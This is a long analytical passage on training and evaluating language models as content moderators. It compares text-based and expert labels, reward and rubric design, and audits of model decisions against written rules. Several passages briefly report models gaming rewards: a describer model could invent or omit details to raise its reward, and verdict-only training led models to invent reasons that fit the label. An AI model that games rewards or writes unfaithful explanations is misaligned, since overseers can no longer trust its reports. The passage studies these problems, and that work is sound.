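The first part checks the final answer against the label. The format part checks that the reasoning and verdict follow the required structure, and the length part favors explanations within a target length. For the rubric part, a judge grades the reasoning against a list of questions, such as whether it correctly compared two profile pictures. The judge can be another language model, or the program can use answers that people have supplied.

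The team measured the effect on one task with two models. The ranges in brackets are the confidence intervals for F1.

| Reward | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 VL 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict and format | 0.49 (0.41–0.58) | 0.47 (0.40–0.55) |
| Verdict, format and length | 0.49 (0.38–0.60) | 0.54 (0.44–0.63) |
| All four parts | 0.61 (0.51–0.71) | 0.60 (0.50–0.70) |

The full reward raised F1 by 0.12 on one model and 0.13 on the other. The intervals overlap, so the real improvement could be much smaller, although the similar gains on both models lend the result some support. Asking for longer explanations did not raise Qwen 3's F1, so its gain came with the grading of the reasoning. F1 measures only whether the verdict matched the label, so a model with a better F1 may still give false reasons.

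The hospital's appeal shows what a rubric would change when the two labels differ. For simplicity, we assume that each part of the reward is either 0 or 1, and that the judge checks the reasoning against the policy's wording.

| Answer | Verdict | Format | Length | Rubric | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the rule correctly, "remove" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Misreads the rule, "keep" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
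| Cites the rule's purpose, "keep" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |

With equal weights, the verdict and the rubric cancel out, so every answer gets the same total, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing. This is better than learning to misread the rule, but the model doesn't learn the exception either. If the judge also had the expert's recorded reason and accepted it, the third answer would score 1 while the others stayed at 0.75, and only the third would have a positive advantage. A platform that collects experts' reasons along with their labels could therefore use those reasons as part of the reward.

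If the verdict counted for slightly more than the rubric, the misreading would score slightly above the correct reading. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so when one answer scores higher than seven that tie, even a tiny difference in reward gives the same advantages as before, +2.65 and −0.38. A platform therefore can't assume that the effect of a penalty for bad reasoning will be in proportion to its size.

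Ahmed and colleagues faced a related risk because they split the job between two models. The first writes a description of an ad and the page it links to, and the second gives a verdict based only on that description and the policy. The first model receives a reward when the second reaches the correct label. After three rounds of training, the system reached an F1 of 79.3% on legitimate ads, the best result in their study. The first model could in principle increase its reward by inventing or omitting details that affect the verdict. The paper includes a formula for a reward that would check descriptions against the ad, but the team gave it a weight of zero because they found that penalizing the model for drifting too far from its starting point was enough.

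That finding may not carry over to labels that contradict the policy. If the label for the hospital's appeal is "keep" and the second model reads the medicines rule literally, the first model does best by describing the post vaguely, perhaps as a request for "supplies". Liu and colleagues got better results by dropping the penalty for drifting, which leaves the rubric as the main protection against false reasoning.

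### Which examples to train on

Liu and colleagues also tested whether a platform could train on fewer posts by choosing them well. They had an untrained Qwen 3 8B answer each training example six times. They called an example "easy" if all six verdicts matched the label, "hard" if none did, and a "disagreement" if the verdicts were mixed. Then they trained on different subsets.

| Training examples | Number | F1 |
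|---|---|---|
| All | 677 | 0.87 |
| Disagreement and easy | 601 | 0.86 |
| Easy only | 566 | 0.79 |
| Disagreement only | 61 | 0.88 |

Training on 61 examples worked as well as training on all 677. This is probably because GRPO's advantages are zero when the model's sampled answers to a post are all right or all wrong, so the model learns little from easy and hard posts. If so, most of the useful information in the expert labels is in the 61 posts where the model's answers were mixed.

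Liu and colleagues report 76 hard examples, 61 disagreements and 566 easy ones, which add up to 703, not 677. The 601 examples left after removing the hard ones would fit a total of 677, but then only 540 could be easy. They also say that removing hard examples consistently improves results over the full set, but in their table it lowered F1 from 0.87 to 0.86. The slightly higher score came from removing the easy examples as well. In the reward experiments, F1 on the same task with the same model was only about 0.6, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

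Dropping hard examples could remove the exceptions a platform most wants to keep, even if it doesn't lower the average score. An untrained model that reads the medicines rule correctly would answer "remove" to the hospital's appeal all six times. The expert label is "keep", so the appeal would count as hard and be discarded. The same would happen to the coded offer if the model never sees the account's history, and to any post that an expert mislabeled. The paper counted about 11% of Meta's training set as hard. A platform should have someone read posts like these before discarding them.

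Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made nearly the opposite choice in *BLM-Guard*. Most of them work at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, and they trained a model to find rule-breaking in video ads. For reinforcement learning, they deliberately collected examples on which the model had failed in all four of its attempts. A reward based only on the verdict would have given the model little to learn from on these examples, but the team's reward had more ways to distinguish one wrong answer from another.

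### Mixing labels and principles in BLM-Guard

BLM-Guard's reward is the sum of three parts. The first gives half a point for naming the right kind of problem, such as misleading marketing, and another half for then naming the specific violation, such as an exaggerated promise of income. The second gives a point for the correct format. For the third, a separate "guide" model reads the answer's reasoning, the correct label and the moderation guidelines. It then writes weighted principles for judging that case, such as that the reasoning should correctly connect cause and effect, and scores the answer against them.

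Because of partial credit and the guide's scores, two answers with the wrong final verdict can still earn different rewards. When all the answers to an ad earn the same reward, Yang and colleagues skip that ad.

The team first fine-tuned the model on explanations that a larger model had written by following the platform's rules, which gave an F1 of 0.867. Reinforcement learning on the label part of the reward raised it to 0.894, and adding the guide's critique raised it to 0.969. The share of ads on which the model correctly named both the problem and the violation rose from 78% to 80%, then to 91%.

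The critique accounts for most of the improvement, which agrees with what Liu and colleagues found about rubrics. But Yang and colleagues built the benchmark they tested on, so other platforms may not see a gain of the same size. Yang and colleagues also report that the reasoning became more consistent with moderation principles, rising from 0.78 to 0.85 out of 1, but those scores are the judgments of another language model, GPT-4o.

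BLM-Guard combines expert labels with rules at several points. Professional moderators labeled some of the ads, rule-based software flagged others, and the team used popular ads with few complaints as examples of acceptable content. The study doesn't separate the results by source or specify how the guide model should handle an expert's label that conflicts with the guidelines. For the hospital's appeal, the guide would receive a label of "keep" and a rule that requires "remove". It might penalize the correct reading of the rule for not matching the label, or invent a principle to justify the label, and so help produce the after-the-fact reasons it is supposed to prevent.

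### OpenAI's hybrid and its rivals

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a model that applies a written policy. Unlike CoPE, it writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The model is an open version of Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI trained on policy labeling tasks, but with reinforcement learning that rewarded it for "mirroring correct judgments from human experts".

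This is the same setup as in the hospital calculation, with the policy text in the prompt and an expert's judgment as the reward. The announcement doesn't say what OpenAI's experts did when a policy gave a bad result, so we can't tell whether the setup caused the same trouble. OpenAI says the training taught the model to reason about how the policy leads to its judgment. That would make most sense if the experts mainly applied the text carefully, which would make their verdicts high-quality text labels.

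The training clearly helped on OpenAI's own test. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that each model had to apply several policies to the same text and got credit only if every verdict was right. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard succeeded on 46.3% of the texts, compared with 32.5% for the general model it came from, 43.2% for GPT-5 with reasoning and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner. These figures are low partly because the test is strict. A model that was right 85% of the time on each of five unrelated policies would get all five right only 44% of the time. On two public benchmarks, the training raised F1 by less, about 2.5 to 4 points across the two model sizes.

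Unlike Meta, OpenAI put no direct pressure on gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning during training, because it wants operators to be able to see how the model reaches its decisions. It warns that the reasoning can contain invented material, including statements that misrepresent the policy. Meta's experiments suggest that leaving explanations out of the reward doesn't fully protect them, since rewarding only the verdict made them shorter and less truthful. But grading explanations may teach the model to write what the judge likes. Either way, operators should check a sample of explanations against the policy before relying on them.

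OpenAI also reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labeled samples have done better than gpt-oss-safeguard, which works from the policy alone. It says a dedicated classifier may be worth the effort for more complex risks. Such a classifier learns from the labeled examples and never sees the policy, so nothing in its input contradicts an expert's exception. If experts regularly keep hospital appeals and remove private requests, a classifier with enough examples can learn the difference without anyone writing it down. However, the platform needs thousands of labels and has to retrain the classifier whenever the policy changes.

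Tens of thousands of labels would show a classifier how the policy applies to cases its writers never described, even if every label strictly followed the text. This is a simpler explanation for OpenAI's remark than the idea that unwritten intent improves moderation. OpenAI gives no scores for these classifiers and doesn't say which kind of label they learned from. A platform would have to train the same model twice on the same posts, once with text labels and once with expert labels, to separate the two explanations, and none of these teams reports having done that.

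## How the trained models treat borderline content

*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) compared the same models trained on two kinds of label for the same items. One kind was a checklist of facts, and the other was people's direct judgments about whether an item broke a rule. All the labels came from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, rather than from trust-and-safety experts, and the rules were invented.

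### Checking features or judging violations

The rules covered clothes in an office or school, school meals, dogs in an apartment building, and comments on a forum. Each rule listed three features, any one of which was a violation. The dog rule, for example, banned dogs that were large, poorly groomed or aggressive-looking. The forum rule banned obscene language, threats, and negative comments about characteristics such as race or religion.

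One group of participants never saw the rule. They said whether each of the three features was present, and the researchers counted a violation if a participant answered yes to any of them. Another group read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their answer. Each setting had 2,000 images or comments, and 20 people in each group labeled every one.

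The two methods should give the same verdicts, but those computed from checklist answers were harsher in all four settings. For meals and dogs, the average share of participants whose answers produced a violation was 15 to 20 percentage points higher with the checklist. For clothes and comments, the gap was under 8 points. Such gaps can reverse a majority vote. If 60% of the checklist group and 42% of the other group found a violation in a school lunch, a majority vote would ban the lunch in the first group and allow it in the second.

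Some harshness could come from computing violations from individual features, because a person who wrongly ticks each feature 5% of the time will wrongly tick at least one of three about 14% of the time. That can't explain all of it, because participants who judged violations directly were also less likely to report 11 of the 12 individual features. The gap also remained when the researchers told a third group what the checklist was for, such as choosing clothes suitable for an office. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong answer could harm someone, and do so less when they are only describing a picture.

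The researchers trained an image model, ResNet-50, and a small language model, ALBERT, on each set of labels and tested them on new items against the direct judgments. Models trained on the checklist labels were less accurate and wrongly reported more violations. On average, they lost as much accuracy as models do when 20% to 40% of their training labels are corrupted. On comments, switching ALBERT to direct judgments improved accuracy by 5.5%, while replacing it with a larger model improved it by only 2.1%. The results on comments were noisy, though, and the accuracy gap wasn't statistically significant in every test.

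These tests used direct judgments as the correct answers, which favored the models trained on such judgments. A platform that wanted its checklist applied mechanically could conclude from the same results that those models are too lenient. The experiment shows that the difference between labels carries over into the trained model, but not which label is right.

The study also isn't an exact comparison of text labels with expert labels, because both groups worked from the same written criteria and neither had precedents or unwritten exceptions to apply. The checklist resembles a very mechanical way of producing text labels, while the direct judgments come from laypeople reading a rule. Experts may not be as lenient as the lay judges, since they are stricter than the text on posts like the coded offer.

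The finding is still relevant to how platforms collect text labels. Facebook's moderators answer guiding questions that resemble the checklist, although they know they are enforcing a rule. If a platform breaks its policy into questions, it could train a harsher model than if it asked the same people directly whether content violates the policy.

### From small classifiers to language models

ResNet-50 and ALBERT had to infer the rule from labels, without access to its text. A current language model can be given the whole policy in its prompt, and its training has already covered a good deal about medicines, hospitals and why rules exist. Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the experiment with such a model, so the size of the effect in current models is unknown.

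There is some evidence about how language models judge rule violations before anyone trains them on either kind of label. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) reports that both a rule's text and its purpose affected models' judgments about whether someone had broken it. Changing the system prompt or the rating scale shifted the answers, but text and purpose both still affected them. On the study's original scenarios, the models leaned toward the text more than the researchers had expected.

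This makes it more plausible that a model could sometimes produce the experts' reason for keeping the hospital's appeal, which reinforcement learning could then reward. But the scenarios did not involve content moderation, and answering a question about a rule is different from enforcing a policy after being told to follow it.

### Disputed cases on Reddit

Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026), in *The Gray Area*, studied cases on which Reddit moderators disagreed. They collected 4.3 million approvals and removals, made over the five years ending in November 2022, from 24 subreddits that publish their moderation logs. They counted a case as disputed if different moderators, human or automated, had taken opposing actions on the same content, and they treated the last action as correct.

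The claim that one case in seven was disputed is based on a figure of 13.5%, which is a share of actions rather than cases. Every disputed case contains at least two actions, so disputed cases make up at most about 8% of the 3.7 million comments in the data. The subreddits also volunteered to publish their logs, and many are political or controversial, so the rate may differ elsewhere.

Many of the disputes began when a bot removed something and a human put it back. The researchers found that 87% of disputed sequences started with a bot and ended with a person, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that cases involving only humans supplied 54% of disputed actions. One filter for transgender topics looked for "tren" and removed a comment containing the word "entrenched". Such a filter is far cruder than a literal reading of a policy, which would at least depend on what the comment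 means.

At least 85% of all bot actions went undisputed, even assuming that the bot took every action in the disputes involving one. Some may have gone undisputed because they were correct, and others because no human looked at them.

Alipour and colleagues tested six language models on 24,000 cases, split evenly between approvals and removals and between disputed and undisputed cases. They gave each model the comment and the subreddit's name, description and rules. The best model, Llama 70B, had a macro-F1 (the average of its F1 scores for approvals and removals) of 0.61 on undisputed human decisions and about 0.51 on disputes between humans. Random guessing would score around 0.5 or less, so the model was close to chance on those disputes.

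It did much better, at 0.59, on disputes that involved a bot. The researchers' measure of difficulty points the same way:

PVI = log₂ p(correct verdict | comment) − log₂ p(correct verdict)

Pointwise V-information (PVI) measures how much reading a comment helps a model predict the verdict. If approvals and removals are equally common and the model gives the correct verdict a probability of 0.8 after reading, PVI is about 0.68. At a probability of 0.3, PVI is about −0.74, meaning that reading the comment made the prediction worse. Disputes between humans had lower PVI than undisputed human decisions, while disputes involving bots had higher PVI. A bot's reversed removal is therefore often a clear mistake. A platform looking for borderline content in its logs should separate these reversals from disagreements between people.

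On disputed cases, Llama 70B also agreed with human moderators slightly more often when they removed a comment than when they approved it. In the statistical model's baseline case, the chance of agreement was about 53% for a removal and 49% for an approval. Agreement depended much more on how clearly the text indicated the verdict. The gap may exist because moderators sometimes approve a comment for reasons outside the text, such as a running joke, but the study didn't test this.

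The low scores don't all reflect difficult judgments. Almost 40% of the comments in the log were there because moderators had acted on an entire thread, which nobody could predict from one comment. Any such comments in the test sample would have lowered the scores for reasons unrelated to the rules. The study also compares volunteer moderators with models that had only been prompted, so it doesn't show how a model trained on the moderators' decisions would perform.

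### Right verdicts under the wrong criterion

A model can score well overall without applying the specific rule it was given. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, tested this with a method called DECO. They asked models to judge the same text under three separate criteria: noticeable offensive language, harmful intent by the author, and usable instructions for causing harm.

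Asking a chatbot how to commit a murder and escape punishment violates the intent criterion but not the instructions criterion, because the question contains no instructions. Llama 3.1 70B flagged it under both.

Existing benchmarks combine these questions into one label, so the researchers had to create separate reference labels. GPT-4.1 scored each text from 0 to 10 on six features without seeing the criteria, and fixed formulas turned the scores into verdicts. For intent, the formula was:

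violation if harmful theme > 3, and approval > 3, and approval − neutrality > 2

"Approval" means how far the text endorses or urges the harmful act, and "neutrality" means how far the author keeps a distance from it, for example by quoting or criticizing. The labels are computed from features, and Balagopalan and colleagues found that such labels are harsher than direct judgments. To check the labels, five people with research backgrounds in language processing labeled 200 texts under the three criteria. Their majority verdict matched DECO's on 82% of texts for language, 84% for intent and 98% for instructions. Neither the labels nor this check shows what a platform's policy experts would have decided.

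On ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots, the four tested models were 90% to 94% accurate against the original combined labels. Zhang and colleagues then looked at the texts on which the intent and instructions criteria required opposite verdicts. The models gave the right pair of verdicts on only 6% to 17% of them:

| Model | Accuracy on ToxicChat's original labels | Both verdicts right when intent and instructions differ |
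|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92% | 6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 94% | 15% |

Flipping a coin for each answer would get both right 25% of the time. A model that always gave the same answer under both criteria would score zero, so these models were mostly repeating one judgment about whether a text seemed harmful. They did better on the other three datasets, scoring from 22% to 53% on this pair of criteria.

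High accuracy on a single criterion can also be misleading when violations are rare. On Civil Comments, a collection of online comments, Gemini 2.5 Pro was 92% accurate on intent but found only 25% of the few violations. The models tended to flag mild, joking or quoted language under the criterion for offensive wording.

The test shows that a high average score is poor evidence that a model is applying the rule in its prompt. It doesn't show that a moderator trained on contradictory policies, as CoPE was, would make the same mistakes. The test used general models, two of them fairly small and all now superseded, and the researchers accept that clearer instructions might help.

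Models also had trouble changing their verdicts when the rules changed but the content stayed the same. Dong, She and colleagues (2026), in *GMP*, tested more than 20 models on 2,000 texts under four sets of rules, including one for esports chat and one for shopping reviews. Anything the rules didn't forbid was allowed, so a general insult was acceptable in esports chat but not in shopping reviews. The models struggled especially when a rule permitted something that their earlier safety training discouraged. Three language models supplied most of the reference labels and people settled the hardest cases, so the benchmark partly measures agreement with other models.

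The line "appeals by hospitals are allowed" in the medicines rule makes the policy more permissive. A model that has learned to treat any request for prescription drugs as dangerous may have more trouble with that line than with a new ban.

### Guidance from policy text or past decisions

No published study appears to have trained one model on both text labels and expert labels for the same posts. Majumdar and colleagues came closest in their study of Bluesky, but they prompted the models instead of training them. They gave the same models either the written policy or examples of posts that Bluesky had already moderated, then compared the models' decisions with their own labels. The example labels came partly from Bluesky's human moderators and partly from an automated service, so they were not expert labels.

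With Gemini 3.5, the two methods gave almost identical F1 scores on random posts, 0.60 with the policy and 0.59 with examples. Gemma 4, an open model from Google, had higher recall with examples than with the policy (0.92 versus 0.67) but lower precision (0.31 versus 0.42). GPT-5.6 also had higher recall and lower precision with examples.

The choice of examples may explain part of this. Each prompt contained ten moderated posts for every type of violation but only ten safe posts in total. Results were worse when the researchers chose the moderated posts most similar to the one under review, and models overused labels such as "rude". Those prompts included similar posts that Bluesky had moderated, but not similar posts it had left alone. A model learning from expert decisions probably needs both, because an expert's decision to keep a similar post shows where an exception starts.

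Majumdar and colleagues also had two researchers judge which model had made the better decision when two models disagreed. Cohen's kappa between the researchers was only 0.27. When one model classified a post as rude and the other classified it as safe, the researchers agreed on the better decision 40% of the time. On posts like these, a model's score depends heavily on who supplied the labels.

### The medicines rule under each kind of training

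Suppose the invented platform trains two copies of one language model. Both have the rule "remove posts that offer or ask for prescription medicines" in the prompt, but one is trained on text labels and the other on expert labels. The table gives their likely verdicts. In one of the posts, a patient offers a stranger two unused insulin pens for free, and neither copy's training data included this kind of post.

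| Post | Trained on text labels | Trained on expert labels | Basis for the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's advertisement | remove | remove | the labels agree |
| Hospital's appeal for insulin | remove | keep | reasoning, with indirect support from Balagopalan and colleagues |
| Coded offer | keep | remove if it sees the account's earlier sales | reasoning |
| Patient's free insulin | remove | uncertain | reasoning |

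Both models can truthfully cite the rule for their verdict on the seller's advertisement. If the platform adds "licensed pharmacies may advertise" and the seller is a licensed pharmacy, the text-trained model should change its verdict. CoPE's scores on policies it hadn't seen give some support for this, though its developers wrote the tests. The expert-trained model may change its verdict less reliably. In the earlier sample of 1,000 posts, the two labels differed on 20, all of them among the 50 posts that at least one label would remove. Following the text would have given the expert-trained model the wrong answer on 40% of those 50 posts. Its training therefore reinforces reliance on the wording less, although nobody has measured how much less.

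Replacing "sleeping pills" with a well-known nickname does little to help a seller get a post past either model, because the post still offers medicine. A new nickname could get the post past both models.

In the case of the hospital's appeal, the text-trained model removes the post and can give an accurate reason, while the expert-trained model keeps it and might cite the rule's purpose. If training rewarded only the verdict, the expert-trained model might instead invent a reason to fit the label, as happened in Meta's experiments.

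Adding or deleting the line "appeals by hospitals are allowed" should change the text-trained model's verdict, but the expert-trained model would probably keep the post either way. That would be a problem in a case like Sri Lanka's, where Meta ended its exception in November 2022. A model trained on decisions from that summer could go on allowing appeals until Meta retrained it.

Some related evidence suggests that training on a fixed standard makes a model hard to redirect. Majumdar and colleagues tested Llama Guard, a safety model trained on its own set of categories. Giving it Bluesky's policy raised its F1 on random posts from 0.14 to 0.24, but the general model it came from scored 0.44 with the same policy. Training a model to accept different policies doesn't always solve the problem. Shieldstral, a safety model built for that purpose, flagged 34% of random posts under Bluesky's policy,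 while its base model flagged about 10%. Both safety models were designed mainly to check conversations with chatbots, so they are only loosely comparable to a moderator trained on experts' decisions.

Dealers can also exploit the exception. If they notice that hospital appeals stay up, they can pose as a clinic, and the expert-trained model may leave their posts up. The text-trained model removes real and fake appeals alike until the platform writes the exception into the policy, and then it has the same weakness. In the Sri Lankan case, the Oversight Board noted that the trade union's website asked donors for a letter from the recipient, an invoice and a picture of the drug's label. A model that sees only the post can't check for safeguards like these, as an expert could.

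The model trained on the written policy leaves up the coded offer "new batch in, same as last time, message me". Adding "including coded offers" to the rule will do little to change this unless the model also receives the account's sales history.

Without that history, the expert-trained model has to learn from the phrase alone and may start removing posts by bakers and soap makers. Even if it learns the phrase, sellers can switch to another. The text-trained model can miss violations in any wording that sounds innocent, while the expert-trained model may mainly miss those in wording its experts haven't yet labeled. No study has tested this comparison, but the low recall on intent in DECO suggests that general models often miss a harmful meaning when the words don't state it.

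The text-trained model should remove the patient's post offering free insulin, because the rule covers free offers as well as sales. The expert-trained model's decision is harder to predict because it depends on what the model learned from the hospital's appeal. It would keep the patient's post if it learned to allow donations or to allow insulin, but not if it learned to trust medical institutions.

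Meta's exceptions to its own rules can be very narrow. The Oversight Board's Sri Lankan decision lists a pandemic exception that allowed people to request or donate three named drugs, for one month in India and two weeks in Nepal. A model trained on the resulting "keep" verdicts should learn that the exception is limited to those drugs, countries and dates. But from the verdicts alone, it could just as easily learn that people may ask for medicine during an emergency.

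If experts share the lay judges' tendency to give the benefit of the doubt, the expert-trained model might lean toward keeping the patient's post. But an expert who has seen people harmed by badly stored insulin might be stricter than a layperson. The text-trained model's answer is easier to predict, but the platform may still dislike it. A one-line exception for free offers would allow the patient's post, but also posts by dealers who offer free samples to attract buyers.

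## Scoring a moderator against both standards and sorting the disagreements

If the invented platform tests its two models only against text labels, the text-trained model will look better, and testing only against expert labels will probably favor the expert-trained one. Scoring each model against both sets of labels makes the comparison fair, but someone still has to go through the disputed posts to find out why the labels differ.

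### One sample, two scores

Suppose the platform draws a new sample of 1,000 posts and gives each one both labels.

| | Expert label: remove | Expert label: keep | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text label: remove | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Text label: keep | 20 | 880 | 900 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

The labels match on 940 posts, or 94%. Chance alone would produce 83.6% agreement (0.10 × 0.08 + 0.90 × 0.92), so Cohen's kappa is about 0.63. Most of the matches are harmless posts with two "keep" labels. Of the 120 posts with at least one "remove" label, the labels differ on 60.

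A model that follows the text perfectly removes 100 posts. The experts would remove 60 of those, so its precision against the expert labels is 60%. The experts would remove 80 posts in total, so its recall is 75%. A model that imitates the experts perfectly has 75% precision and 60% recall against the text labels. F1 is 0.67 in both cases, so either model would look mediocre when scored against the other's labels.

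A much worse model can get the same score. Suppose it removes 50 of the 60 posts labeled "remove" under both standards, none of the disputed posts, and 20 posts labeled "keep" under both.

| | Number of posts | Removed by the text follower | Removed by the careless model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both labels say remove | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| Only the text label says remove | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Only the expert label says remove | 20 | 0 | 0 |
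| Both labels say keep | 880 | 0 | 20 |
| F1 against expert labels | | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| F1 against text labels | | 1.00 | 0.59 |

The careless model makes 30 decisions that are wrong under both standards, and the text follower makes none. A platform that counts removals separately in the four groups can see this before it decides which standard is right.

### Reddit's test of derivable decisions

O'Herlihy and Català (2026), in *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, describe the same problem at Reddit, where they both work. The trap is to treat every departure from a human label as an error, even when the rules allow more than one decision. They propose checking instead whether the model's decision follows from the rules, and tried this on more than 193,000 moderation decisions a model had made offline.

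A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, audits the first model's decision to remove or approve a post. It receives the post, the decision, Reddit's platform-wide rules, and the community's own rules and precedents. It writes out its reasoning, cites a rule, weighs the precedents, and says whether the rules could also support the opposite decision. It then gives one of three ratings. A decision is "robustly defensible" if an explicit rule clearly authorizes it, "plausibly defensible" if the rules are ambiguous but could support it, and "indefensible" if no rule authorizes it or the reasoning relies on ideas absent from the rules. O'Herlihy and Català require the citation first so that the auditor commits to a rule before rating the decision.

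They compute two figures from the audits:

Defensibility Index = robustly or plausibly defensible decisions / all decisions

Ambiguity Index = decisions whose opposite the rules could also support / all decisions

The main results come from a random sample of normal traffic in 398 communities and a "balanced" sample with extra contested cases. The human labels came from community moderators, so the study doesn't compare the model with a platform's policy experts.

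| | Random sample | Balanced sample |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions audited | 26,902 | 19,899 |
| F1 against moderators' labels | 45.7% | 54.3% |
| Defensibility Index | 92.3% | 87.3% |
| Ambiguity Index | 18.3% | 24.9% |
| Model's misses that the auditor rated defensible | 79.8% | 80.6% |
| Decisions that matched the moderator but were indefensible | about 6% | 5.8% |

O'Herlihy and Català call the gap between F1 and the Defensibility Index their central result. The gap is 46.6 percentage points in one sample and 33 in the other, but F1 excludes harmless posts that the model correctly leaves up, whereas the Defensibility Index counts every decision. The perfect text follower in the invented sample agrees with the experts on 94% of posts, yet its F1 against them would be 67%, 33 points below its Defensibility Index of 100%.

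It is fairer to compare the Defensibility Index with simple agreement. In the balanced sample, the model and the moderators disagreed on 6,760 decisions and agreed on the other 66%. The index is still much higher, by 21 points.

The auditor rated 1,311 (19.4%) of those 6,760 decisions indefensible and accepted the rest. It also rejected roughly 9% of the decisions on which the model and the moderators agreed. A disagreement was therefore about twice as likely as an agreement to involve a decision the rules didn't support, so agreement with moderators has some value as a measure, though it is crude.

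### What the audit can't establish

A defensible decision by the model doesn't show that the moderator was wrong, because the rules may support both verdicts. O'Herlihy and Català accept this and regard some ambiguity as useful flexibility. But they don't report auditing the moderators' opposite decisions in the same way. If the auditor would also have accepted most of those, the 80% figure mainly shows that Reddit's rules often support either decision.

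Approvals are also easier to defend than removals, because a removal needs a rule that forbids the post, while an approval needs only the absence of a clear violation. The "misses" in the table are all approvals of posts that moderators removed, so the high share of defensible ones is partly to be expected. A model that approved everything would be a useful comparison, but the study doesn't include one.

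The auditor rejected most obviously wrong decisions. When the researchers reversed 123 decisions, the auditor's confidence score and a check on the cited rule caught 115. They did worse on 77 decisions with spurious justifications. The paper reports that the checks caught 54 of these but then analyzes 39 that they missed, and these figures are inconsistent. All 39 were approvals of posts that should have been removed, and they cited real rules whose wording was open to interpretation. Some of the "defensible" misses in the main results could be the same kind of error.

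The Ambiguity Index has a different flaw, which is that it counts plainly wrong decisions as ambiguous because the rules support the opposite decision. In a rerun of the random sample, the index was about 22%. Roughly 7 of those 22 points came from decisions that the auditor had rated indefensible, so nearly a third of the measured ambiguity may be ordinary error.

The auditor's own reliability is uncertain too. In one analysis the same Gemini model was both moderator and auditor, which could make the auditor too willing to accept the decisions. Accepting more decisions would raise the Defensibility Index, so O'Herlihy and Català are wrong to argue that an auditor biased toward the moderation model would have produced a low one.

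They also reran 100 cases 1,000 times each, half of them chosen because earlier ratings had flipped. Even at the setting with the least randomness, the auditor wavered on 44, rating the same decision indefensible in between 10% and 90% of the runs. To predict which ratings are shaky, the study proposes a score based on the auditor's own probabilities, which is approximately:

S = exp(0.63 log p − 0.36 q)

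Here p is the probability the auditor gave to its rating, and q is the probability it gave to the opposite decision also being justified. If p is 0.99 and q is 0.05, S is about 0.98, but if both are 0.9, S falls to about 0.68. The researchers fitted these weights to the auditor's ratings, so S estimates whether the auditor would call a decision defensible, even where the auditor misreads a rule. They also compared S with the opinions of 121 survey respondents on 30 cases, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.66. That is reasonable support for S, but 30 cases are too few to show which rules the auditor misreads.

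### The same rules at three levels of detail

Better evidence that the auditor responds to the rules comes from r/AskReddit, a community whose moderators have refined their rules for more than a decade. O'Herlihy and Català audited the same 37,286 decisions three times. The auditor first saw only the rule titles, then the sidebar version, which adds brief descriptions and examples, and finally the full wiki, which adds exceptions and edge cases.

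| Rules the auditor saw | Defensibility Index | Ambiguity Index | Indefensible decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titles | 97.4% | 18.2% | 962 |
| Sidebar | 98.0% | 8.8% | 757 |
| Full wiki | 98.1% | 7.4% | 722 |

Nearly all the reduction in ambiguity came from adding the short descriptions. The Ambiguity Index fell most for removals, from 32.0% with titles alone to 10.2% with either longer version. A platform with vague rules could therefore get much of the benefit by adding a sentence or two of explanation and an example to each rule. But this result comes from one well-run community, so we can't tell how far it generalizes, and the wiki's exceptions change what some rules permit as well as explaining them.

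More detail hardly changed the Defensibility Index because even the titles supported most decisions. Using the index alone to check a policy is therefore risky, since a short, vague rulebook can score very well by giving the auditor few grounds to reject a decision.

O'Herlihy and Català propose using the two indices to decide where a model can act without human review. A community qualifies if it has at least 25 audited decisions, a Defensibility Index of 90% or more and an Ambiguity Index of 15% or less. Other communities keep human reviewers. In a simulation, communities that passed this "Governance Gate" accounted for 78.6% of decisions. The share of indefensible decisions was 2.72% in those communities, compared with 5.66% overall. That is a reduction of 52%, although the paper reports 64.9%. Reddit had not put the gate into production when the paper came out.

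The gate doesn't protect against clear rules that cover too much. On the invented platform, removing the hospital's appeal for insulin is robustly defensible. A model that removed every such appeal would score well on both indices and pass the gate, even if every expert would overrule it. The gate can show where the text is clear enough to automate, but the platform still has to ask its experts whether following it there gives good results.

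### A procedure for each disputed post

O'Herlihy and Català sort disagreements between the model and the moderator into three causes: the model made an error, the moderator enforced an unwritten norm, or the rules allowed both decisions. They don't say how many disagreements had the second cause and how many had the third. They also have no category for a moderator's mistake, and they group unwritten norms with context that only the moderator had.

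A platform can separate five causes of disagreement by asking four questions in order. The questions work both when two training labels differ and when a finished model's verdict differs from the reviewer's. When the training labels differ, "the model" means whoever or whatever supplied the text label.

1. Did both sides see the same material? Show each of them the whole post, the relevant account history and the policy version in force that day, then ask for a new verdict. If the verdicts now match, the cause was missing context.
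2. Does the policy support both verdicts? Two people who know the policy, and don't know who gave which verdict, try to justify "remove" and then "keep" from its wording. If both verdicts hold up, the cause is ambiguity.
3. Does the policy support only the reviewer's verdict? Then the model made an error.
4. If the policy supports only the model's verdict, does the reviewer stand by hers after seeing the relevant line? If she withdraws it, she made an error. If she gives a reason and other experts independently reach the same verdict, she was applying an unwritten norm. If the other experts disagree with her, the policy team has to decide whether the norm exists.

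The first step is to check context, because we can't learn anything about the policy by comparing verdicts on different material. In the second step, "keep" is defensible if a fair reader finds no violation or finds that an exception applies.

| Cause | Example | Remedy in the training data | Remedy for a finished model |
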